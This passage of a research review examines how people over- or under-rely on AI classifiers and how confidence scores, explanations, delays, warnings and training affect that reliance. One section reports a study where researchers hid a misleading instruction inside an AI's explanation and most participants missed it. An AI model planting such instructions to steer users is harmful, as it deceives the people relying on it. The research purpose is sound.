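| Only the person right | 14 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 18 |

After editing, the person and the model agree on 86 cases instead of 62, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. The answers they agree on are correct 79% of the time, down from 90%. The model disagrees with 12 of the person's 30 errors, compared with 24 before editing. It also disagrees less often when the person is right, so its disagreements are more often correct, but the person has fewer chances to discover a mistake.

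If the person accepts only predictions that match their own answer, editing raises acceptance of correct predictions from 70% to 85% and of wrong ones from 30% to 90%. Over-reliance triples, although the model's accuracy doesn't change. Relative self-reliance would be 100% before and after editing, because the measure excludes cases where the person and the model make the same mistake.

None of the studies of rule editing described here measured how many errors people shared with the model before and after their edits, but Chen and colleagues warn that a model can reinforce wrong reasoning when users lack knowledge. Retraining on people's decisions carries a related risk, because a model's recommendations change human decisions, which then become training data for the next model (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024). This process can settle where the model performs as well as the people using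 it and seems to have nothing left to learn, even though both could be more accurate.

A designer could preserve a second opinion by keeping an unedited copy of the model and showing users where the two versions disagree. CoExplain does something similar by showing the user's tree beside an improved one, and the improvements come partly from data the user didn't write. But participants accepted about 90% of the suggested edits, and two sliders let them limit how far suggestions could depart from their own rules. A user who sets both sliders high, as one participant did to keep a favoured attribute, will see fewer of the corrections the data might have prompted.

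## Do confidence scores and explanations help people tell right predictions from wrong ones?

An interface can also show people how confident the model is, how often it has been right on similar cases, or why it chose the label, without letting them edit anything. In one experiment, confidence scores and records on similar cases led people to accept more right predictions and reject more wrong ones with low scores. But people also accepted more wrong predictions with high scores. Explanations often make people more likely to accept both right and wrong predictions, except where people can use them to check the answer.

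### What a calibrated score can show

A classifier usually computes a probability for every possible label, and its confidence is the probability of the label it predicts. Confidence is calibrated if predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for other levels. Suppose a bird classifier labels 100 photographs and gives each prediction one of only two confidence scores.

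| Confidence shown | Photographs | Right labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |

The scores of 60% are calibrated, but the scores of 90% are 10 points too high. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6 points. Showing 80% instead of 90% would reduce it to zero.

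A classifier that is right on 72 of the 100 photographs and shows 72% every time also has a calibration error of zero. Its score is accurate but doesn't help people decide which labels to reject. For that, the score also has to be higher for right predictions than for wrong ones.

Even a low confidence score isn't always a reason to reject a prediction. With two possible labels, the model predicts the more probable one, so its calibrated confidence can't fall below 50%. Someone who rejects a 60% prediction just because of the score is choosing a label with a 40% chance of being right. People can use low scores to see where their own knowledge is most likely to be useful, but they need some relevant knowledge to improve on the prediction.

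### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

An early experiment found this gap between trust and accuracy. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online participants to judge from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of 10 it was right about similar people. Half the participants saw the model's predictions, and the others had to decide whether to hand each case to the model without seeing its prediction.

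In a study by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust case by case, even when they couldn't see the prediction, but did not make the final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge that lets them correct the model's errors. For example, if a model and a person are each right on 60% of the low-confidence cases, passing those cases to the person leaves accuracy on them at 60%.

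The participants may have had little such knowledge. To help them, the researchers showed how many people out of 10 with each attribute, such as a certain job, earned more than $50,000. These figures came from the model's training data, so they may have led people to make the same mistakes as the model. Each of the eight conditions also had only nine people, too few to detect a small gain in accuracy.

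A wrong prediction may mislead even people who could classify the image correctly on their own. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) studied ways of presenting a model's uncertainty about skin-cancer images. Working alone, participants got only 53% of the images right, but more than half of them correctly classified two of the three images that the model got wrong. After they saw the model's predictions, their accuracy rose on every image the model had right and fell on every image it had wrong.

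### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the effects of miscalibrated confidence scores. In each of two experiments, 126 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw the model's label and confidence, and could then change their answer. The model's accuracy was 70% in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

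In the first experiment, only 26% of people with the overconfident model and 29% of people with the underconfident one recognised that it was miscalibrated. In the second, the researchers told people in advance whether the model was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on each of ten practice answers and then on the model's accuracy. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated model then recognised the problem.

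| Average confidence | Warning and feedback | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

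Misuse here means switching to a wrong suggestion, and disuse means not switching to a right one. The disuse rates seem to include cases where the right suggestion matched the person's first answer and there was nothing to switch, so the differences between groups are more informative than the high rates themselves.

Overconfidence increased misuse from 28% to 41%. The warning and feedback brought misuse back down to 32% but raised disuse from 73% to 80%. Over the 30 photographs in the main task, people switched to a wrong suggestion about one fewer time on average, and to a right one about one and a half fewer times. Accuracy hardly changed. People became less willing to follow the model, but there was no clear sign that they got better at judging when to follow it.

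They also trusted the model's predictions less, even though the predictions were just as accurate. Average trust was 5.2 out of 7 without the warning and 4.4 with it. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example of overconfidence was a model that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, a gap twice as large as the real one. Li and colleagues also recruited separately for the two experiments and always combined the warning with feedback, so we can't tell how much effect the warning had by itself.

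Confidence scores can have an even larger effect when they are closely tied to correctness. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. After answering alone, people saw the AI's answer with a label of high, medium or low confidence. Their published odds convert to these percentages:

| AI's confidence | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Switched from a right answer to wrong advice |
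|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 32% |
| Low | 14% | 12% |

Labeling advice as high-confidence made people much more likely to take correct advice, but also much more likely to abandon their own correct answer for wrong advice. They mostly ignored advice labeled low-confidence, whether or not it was correct.

Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence, and by only 2 points where the confidence labels were reversed. Fregosi and colleagues call the first group calibrated, but this condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration. If a model's confidence were always high when it was right and low when it was wrong, its confidence would identify every error. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what a developer could expect from recalibrating a real classifier. Everyone also saw the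 same advice and confidence label on a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles could explain part of the gain.

### When 90% doesn't feel like 90%

People may misjudge even a calibrated score. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, drew on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. According to the theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The perceived size of a stated probability p is

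w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ set to 0.71, which earlier research estimated for people in the United States, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% like about 17%. Nizri and colleagues corrected for this by inverting the formula, so their interface shows a little over 90% when the calibrated probability is 79%.

The researchers tested the correction on 150 people who used rain forecasts to decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity, and on 175 people who decided whether to approve loans. Calibration alone reduced the model's expected calibration error from 8.9 points to 0.8 for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans, but people's decisions followed the calibrated scores no more closely than the original ones. With the correction, decisions followed the model significantly more closely in both tasks. Participants reported about the same trust in all the versions that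 used real predictions.

However, Nizri and colleagues measured the correlation between predictions and decisions, which doesn't show whether people got better at rejecting wrong predictions. The corrected scores are also miscalibrated by the usual definition, since predictions shown with a score of just over 90% come true about 79% of the time. Li and colleagues found that this kind of overconfidence increased misuse.

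These results can be reconciled if people often give good advice too little weight. Exaggerated confidence would then raise accuracy by making them accept more good advice, even if they also accepted more bad advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that overstating a model's confidence could make people's decisions more accurate. As with the adjustable forecasts, the benefit would depend on the model being better than its users.

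### The model's record on similar cases

A system can also express reliability by showing how often the model has been right about similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this record with other displays in an experiment in which 272 people judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The model was 80% accurate.

The researchers produced the record by training a decision tree to predict when the model would be wrong. The tree sorted similar people into groups, and the interface showed the model's accuracy for each person's group, such as 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy. The tree correctly predicted only 66% of the time whether the model was right.

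Participants judged 40 cases, and the model got 8 of them wrong. The researchers chose these 8 so that the confidence score and record were both below 80% for four and both above 80% for the other four. The acceptance rates in the table are estimates calculated from the published regressions for a 37-year-old participant who got 8 of the 10 practice cases right.

| Information shown | Average score | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted, low scores | Wrong predictions accepted, high scores |
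|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Label only | 79.0% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| Label and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 95% | 69% | 88% |
| Label and confidence | 82.5% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| Label, overall accuracy and record | 81.5% | 97% | 47% | 91% |

Telling people that the model was 80% accurate made them accept slightly more predictions of every kind. On these estimates, it did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones, as d′ was about 0.8, compared with 0.9 for the label alone. Confidence scores raised d′ to about 1.2, and the record raised it to about 1.4. Most of the gain in accuracy came from accepting more right predictions. On wrong predictions, the benefit of low scores and the harm of high scores largely cancelled out.

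That balance depends on the researchers having split the errors evenly. If most of a classifier's errors came with high scores, both displays could increase over-reliance. Accuracy in the confidence and record groups was reliably higher than in the separately recruited group without a model. But the record's 2.5-point advantage over the label alone could be due to chance, as could the 1-point difference between the record and confidence scores. People also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which is rare in ordinary use.

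*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies these results to medicine and recommends telling doctors how a system has performed on similar cases. It describes this information as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data give this claim little support. People who saw the system's record on similar cases were significantly more likely to accept confidently wrong predictions than people who saw only the label. They accepted slightly fewer of these predictions than people who saw confidence scores, but that difference was not statistically significant.

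The record and a confidence score may not differ much. The confidence display used by Zhang and colleagues showed people how often the model was right about similar individuals, which is almost the same information that the record gave them. If the scores are well calibrated, the two differ partly in wording. A record has the advantage that a developer can calculate it from past results even when the model's own scores are unreliable.

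### Why explanations might expose errors, and why they often don't

Explanations could help people catch errors by giving them something to judge besides the label. If a classifier highlights the background as its reason for predicting Summer Tanager, a user who knows nothing about tanagers can still see that something is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that explanations could also reveal uncertainty. When a model has low confidence, no single feature may contribute much to its prediction, and people who see this may trust the prediction less. They tested this in a second experiment by showing people how each attribute had contributed to a prediction, and found no perceptible effect on trust calibration.

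Earlier studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in those studies were usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake reviews, people got 51% right alone, the model got 87%, and the two together got 75%. Anything that makes people accept more of such a model's predictions will improve their accuracy, whether or not it helps them notice errors.

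Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks and test items on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. In every condition, people working with the model did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the net change was small.

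Showing people evidence against a prediction may help a little. In a pilot study with 50 beer reviews, people over-relied on the model less when they saw highlighted words supporting each of the two possible labels than when they saw only those supporting the predicted label. The researchers then tried explaining the alternative only when the model's confidence was low. This did not significantly improve team accuracy, although it seemed to move people's agreement with the model in the right direction.

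Physicians showed a similar pattern in a study covered by DOTmed, a trade publication. Some received local explanations, which concern the particular diagnosis, and others global explanations, which describe how the system works in general. When the AI was right, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time. At these rates, local explanations would make the AI's errors slightly harder to catch, but would still lead to more right diagnoses overall if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time.

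### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments described earlier, reply that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a while, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In their experiments, such explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard. In an easy maze, people could find the exit themselves, so an explanation saved them little effort.

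This could explain why highlighted words helped so little in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. To tell whether a beer review is positive, people still have to read it, because the highlights may have left out a sentence that changes its meaning.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that describing the model's reasoning accurately is not enough. For example, an explanation might correctly attribute a prediction of Summer Tanager to the bird's red body. The user can confirm that the body is red and still not know whether the bird is a Cardinal. They add that most tasks offer no easy way to verify an answer, whatever the explanation, which would limit what better explanations could achieve.

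Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) argue in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* that two common explanation methods in medicine don't let a physician verify the diagnosis. These are saliency maps, which mark influential parts of an image, and Shapley values, which give each feature a share of the credit for a prediction.

### Showing the prediction first and the explanation later

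When people see a prediction and its explanation together, researchers can't tell which one changed their minds. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* by having 27 students work out which panel completed a visual pattern. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap of the areas that influenced the AI's answer.

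| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, but their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy. In an analysis of 206 answers, accuracy stayed at 34% after the explanation when the AI was wrong, and fell from 65% to 62% when it was right. Students had already answered twice before seeing the explanation, so it might have more influence if it came earlier.

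In two further experiments, Cohen and colleagues showed participants all the information at once and compared different kinds of support. Each participant answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six. The researchers counted an error as recovered only if the participant rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

One hundred students worked on the visual puzzles alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Accuracy was 25% without AI and between 54% and 61% with it, with no reliable difference among the four kinds of support. People who saw written explanations recovered from 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for people who saw the probability of each possible answer. That difference might have been due to chance, and the two groups saw predictions from different models.

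The results were quite different for 80 students who answered law-school admission questions with ChatGPT-5.

| Support | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Prediction and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

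Here the AI's explanations improved results on both right and wrong predictions, and only the group that saw them did better than the AI's own 60%. The improvement in overall accuracy is statistically strong. The evidence on recovery is harder to judge because the paper prints the same test result for both measures, so one of them is probably a copying error. There were also only four wrong predictions, so the recovery result may have depended on how revealing those four explanations happened to be.

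The argument about verification may partly explain the difference between the tasks. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer choice, so a reader could check its remarks against the question's wording and perhaps notice that another choice fitted better. A written explanation of a visual puzzle is harder to check, because the reader has to turn the words back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about the match between explanation and task.

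The usefulness of the probabilities also depended on the model. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers on the law-school questions, so its scores could do little to help people spot errors. The visual-puzzle model spread its probabilities more widely. Cohen and colleagues calculated that if people's answers had counted only when the model's top two choices were within 10 percentage points of each other, accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%. The improvement would have come entirely from agreement with right predictions, which would have risen from 76% to 95%, while recovery from errors would have fallen from 38% to 31%.

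## Do delays, warnings and practice reduce over-reliance?

Designers can also change how people work by making them answer before they see the label, wait for the label, or practise finding the system's mistakes. Several of these measures reduced over-reliance in experiments, but it is harder to tell whether people got better at spotting wrong predictions or only accepted fewer predictions overall.

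### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision and makes a person think about the case. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs do this in medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements for one of them. In a quarter of the meals, it had missed the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

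The three forcing designs were:

- Answering first: people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- Waiting: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- Asking: the suggestion stayed hidden unless people clicked a button to see it.

The researchers compared these with two designs that showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately. One of the two also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Some participants worked without AI. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace. The last row is an estimate from the first two.

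| | No AI | Shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right choice, AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Over-reliance fell by 16 percentage points, while acceptance of right suggestions fell by only about 5. On these figures, d′ rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so people seem to have become somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, as well as less willing to accept suggestions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the small loss on right suggestions cancelled most of the gain on wrong ones.

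Forcing also recovered less than half of the accuracy people lost to wrong suggestions, measured against people without AI, who chose correctly on 49% of those meals. The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than waiting for the AI's suggestion or asking for it.

People had a good chance of finding the AI's errors if they looked. If the AI missed the rice, for example, they could notice by comparing its list of ingredients with the photograph.

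### What forcing cost, and who benefited

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the designs that showed the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less inclined to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but these last two differences could be due to chance. People found the task equally difficult with both kinds of design.

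Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. They base this mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. Those correlations might also arise because people who are more trusting check the system's answers less, whatever the design.

The researchers then split participants into two halves by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct choices of ingredient by similar amounts in both halves, from 8% to 29% in the higher-scoring half and from 9% to 26% in the lower-scoring half. The halves differed more on the complete decision, which included the replacement. Correct answers rose from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half and from 3% to 6% in the lower-scoring half,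 where the rise could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing mainly benefits people who already like to think hard, but they compared the designs separately within each half, which is weak evidence that the benefits differed.

The half with higher scores benefited more from forcing but liked it less. Their average trust was 3.56 with forcing and 3.89 without it, while the other half's was 3.93 both times.

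Forcing designs have not always worked. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was clearest among people with a low need for cognition. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites more encouraging earlier work, in which well-framed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. It also describes a study of highlights that slowed readers down, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction, but too much became a burden.

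### Getting attached to a first answer

People who have to answer first may just become harder to persuade. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Everyone answered, saw an AI's suggestion, and answered again. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong.

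Spillner and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the time people spent on their first answer went with an 18% lower likelihood of changing it. Yet first answers were right about 65% of the time whether people took less than 2 seconds or more than 20, so people held on more firmly to answers that were no more likely to be right. Harder cases probably took longer, so the extra time may still have helped accuracy.

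The analysis of time combined right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether slower people resisted mainly the wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues suggest that answering first may increase under-reliance as well as reduce over-reliance. This concern is reasonable, because people who answered first in the earlier image-classification experiment made less accurate final decisions.

Answering first also does little to catch mistakes that the person and the model share. People spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them. In one easy case, the researchers hid an instruction in the AI's explanation that told readers to choose the wrong option. All the participants had first given the same answer as the AI, and 87% of them missed the instruction.

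### Support that changes with a person's trust

Delaying every case slows people down even when they are already being careful. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore intervened only when people's trust was very low or very high. In their experiments, laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

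These ratings predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. (These rates cover only cases where the doctor had first disagreed with the AI.)

If the last trust rating was below 5, the system added a few sentences supporting its next answer. If it was above 8, the system gave one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. Each intervention was tested separately against no intervention. Supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust by 13% to 31%, and opposing explanations reduced over-reliance at high trust by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. Showing either kind on every problem generally worked less well.

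Srinivasan and Thomason then used both kinds of explanation in an experiment with a real language model and 30 people in each group.

| Cases where person and model first disagreed | No intervention | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust: right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust: wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low or high trust: sum of both error rates | 83.5% | 68.2% |
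| Low or high trust: final answers correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The fall in the sum means that the gap between how often people took right advice and how often they took wrong advice widened from 16.5 to 31.8 points. This could reflect better judgment of individual answers, but it doesn't establish it, because the gap can also widen when people become less extreme in how readily they accept advice. Suppose a distrustful person with a d′ of 1 accepts 31% of right advice and 7% of wrong advice, a gap of 24 points. If they become readier to accept advice while their d′ stays at 1, they might accept 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points. Moving people away from blanket acceptance or rejection is useful even if they don't get better at telling right advice from wrong.

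Another weakness of the comparison is that the explanations affect people's answers, and those answers affect their later trust. That trust determines which cases count as low or high trust, so the cases at each level may involve different problems or different people in the two groups.

When trust was high, making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could respond reduced the sum of the error rates and improved accuracy. A 10-second message saying that the AI was thinking, shown when trust was low, had little effect. The message was untrue, because the AI did no extra reasoning.

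All of this depends on people reporting their trust after every case, which few reviewers would put up with. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier cases, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five cases. The best estimate correlated at only 0.51 with people's own ratings, and no method had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting low or high trust. Participants also learned the correct answer after each case, which a reviewer of pre-filled labels usually doesn't. With a fixed threshold, high trust also counts as a problem even when the model is much more accurate than its user.

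### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes much less work to build. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI label appeared above each of the first 60 images. The label was wrong on 10 of them, all with the same colour in a narrow majority of 60% to 40%. Participants then classified 25 more images without the AI.

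In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read neither statement. In the second and third experiments, some people read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

The table gives error rates in three cases: on images the AI got wrong, on their counterparts in which the other colour had the narrow majority and the AI was right, and on images of the first kind again after the AI was removed. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two versions of the task.

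| Information given | AI wrong | AI right, mirror image | First kind, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: none | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Study 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Study 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Study 2: none | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| Study 2: warning | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| Study 3: none | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Study 3: warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Study 3: warning, no AI at any stage | 4% | 13% | 6% |

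In the first two experiments, people who read about errors rejected more wrong labels but almost no more right ones. They got better at telling the two apart, which was possible because anyone could check a label by looking at the colours. Li and colleagues had earlier tested a confidence warning on a harder task, recognising cities, and it made people reject more right suggestions as well as more wrong ones.

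Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right. The direct comparison of the two messages doesn't firmly support this, because the gap between 13% and 20% could be due to chance. Only the group that read "20% wrong" did reliably better than the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the assisted images.

The third experiment repeated the second, but this time the warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on. Over all 60 images, both assisted groups made about twice as many mistakes as people working alone (about 3.8 with the warning and 3.9 without it, compared with 1.9). Once the AI was off, people who had seen the warning no longer made reliably more mistakes than people who had never used the AI, while those who hadn't seen it still did. But the two assisted groups didn't differ reliably, so it is uncertain whether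 the warning helped.

Misjudging the AI's overall reliability can't explain these mistakes. In the third experiment, participants in the two assisted groups who had noticed errors estimated its error rate at 20% and 19% on average, close to the true 17%. They still trusted it too much on the images it got wrong.

People alone were about 97% accurate in this task and the AI 83%, so nearly any measure that made people ignore the AI would have helped.

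### Outcomes that contradict the AI

Unlike a general warning about errors, outcomes could show people which judgments were wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether 223 physicians would learn from patients' recoveries that an AI's classification was worthless. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had classified half as highly sensitive to a treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then saw whether that patient recovered.

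The classification was unrelated to the results. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both classes recovered with the treatment and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, the recovery rate was 70% with or without the treatment, so it had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each class from 0 to 100.

| | High sensitivity | Low sensitivity | Correct rating |
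|---|---|---|---|
| Effective treatment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective treatment: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless treatment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless treatment: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians left an average of about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated. With an effective treatment, that would mean six or seven fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, physicians believed in both the classification and the treatment, although the treatment had no effect.

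The physicians' own choices partly limited the evidence they had. To learn whether a treatment works, a physician has to leave some patients untreated, but in the first experiment physicians withheld it from only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients. The comparison between classes was also noisy. A physician who treated 27 patients in one class and 17 in the other could easily see recovery rates 10 percentage points apart by chance when the true rates were equal. But chance can't explain why so many physicians erred in the direction of the AI's labels.

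Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and had no reason to think the system was untested. They argue that the ratings of effectiveness should still have reflected the recoveries. All the physicians saw both the classification and the outcomes, so the experiments show that seeing the outcomes didn't remove the AI's influence, but not whether it reduced that influence.

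The experiments also cannot measure discrimination, because the AI made no good classifications to distinguish from bad ones. The feedback was less direct than it would be for a bird photograph. Someone who learns that a bird was a Cardinal knows that "Summer Tanager" was wrong, but one patient's recovery is almost no evidence of whether the AI classified that patient correctly.

### Practice at finding faults

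In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave people direct feedback in a training exercise that also involved editing. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They answered, saw an AI's label with the ten most influential words highlighted, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 8 of the 10 reviews before the exercise and 8 of the 10 after it.

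In between, most participants did a debugging exercise on eight other reviews. They corrected the colours that showed which label each word supported, and said whether the AI's label was right. After each review they learned the correct answer and which highlights they had missed. The researchers hoped this would teach people when to believe a label. A control group judged the same eight reviews without the exercise or feedback.

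| People who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 38% | 30% |
| Switched from a right answer to wrong advice | 36% | 39% |

Afterwards, people accepted correct advice less often and were no better at resisting wrong advice. If anything, they became worse at telling the two apart. Their trust scores on questionnaires fell only slightly, and the drop could be due to chance.

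He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early in the exercise gave people a bad impression of it. The drop in switching to correct advice was largest, from 43% to 29%, among people who started with the AI's worst examples, although the order of examples made no reliable difference overall. People also underrated the AI from the beginning. They guessed that it had been right on about 6 of the first 10 reviews, when it had been right on 8, and the exercise didn't correct this.

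The examples in the exercise probably didn't help. Half of the AI's labels in the exercise were wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task, so anyone who took the exercise as typical would have learned to trust the AI too little. The researchers also balanced the examples so that helpful highlights came with wrong labels as often as with right ones, so people could get better at repairing highlights without learning a reliable sign that a label was wrong.

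It is also possible that the exercise did no harm. The change from the first ten reviews to the last ten didn't differ reliably between the exercise and control groups. Sessions averaged 51 minutes, so tiredness may have caused some of the decline.

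## Which cases and which parts of a prediction should people be asked to check?

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs and gets 20 wrong, and a reviewer has time to look closely at only 20. A random 20 will contain about 4 of the errors. If the 20 with the lowest confidence scores contain 12, checking those instead lets the reviewer catch up to three times as many. The choice of what to check also matters within a photograph, because a concept bottleneck model may use dozens of concepts when only a few could change the label. People don't always find those few on their own. In the experiments with emails and sparrows, they left most of the wrong concepts unchanged.

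### Automate, assist or leave alone

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a way to decide which cases an AI should settle by itself and what people should see on the others. For a task with two possible answers, such as true and false, it works like this:

1. Show people the AI's probability that each statement is true, and record how often they decide correctly at each probability.
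2. Work out how often following the AI would be right. If its probabilities are calibrated, a statement marked 24% is false 76% of the time, so following the AI is right 76% of the time.
3. Let the AI decide wherever following it is more accurate than asking a person.
4. For the remaining cases, use the same records to predict whether people would do better with the exact probability, a rougher version or no prediction.

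The method doesn't need a theory of how people reason, because the records of how often they are right already reflect the effects of laziness, overconfidence and distrust. It does assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. For example, it assumes they are equally accurate on statements marked 57% whether the AI gave each statement that probability or the system showed the average for a group of statements.

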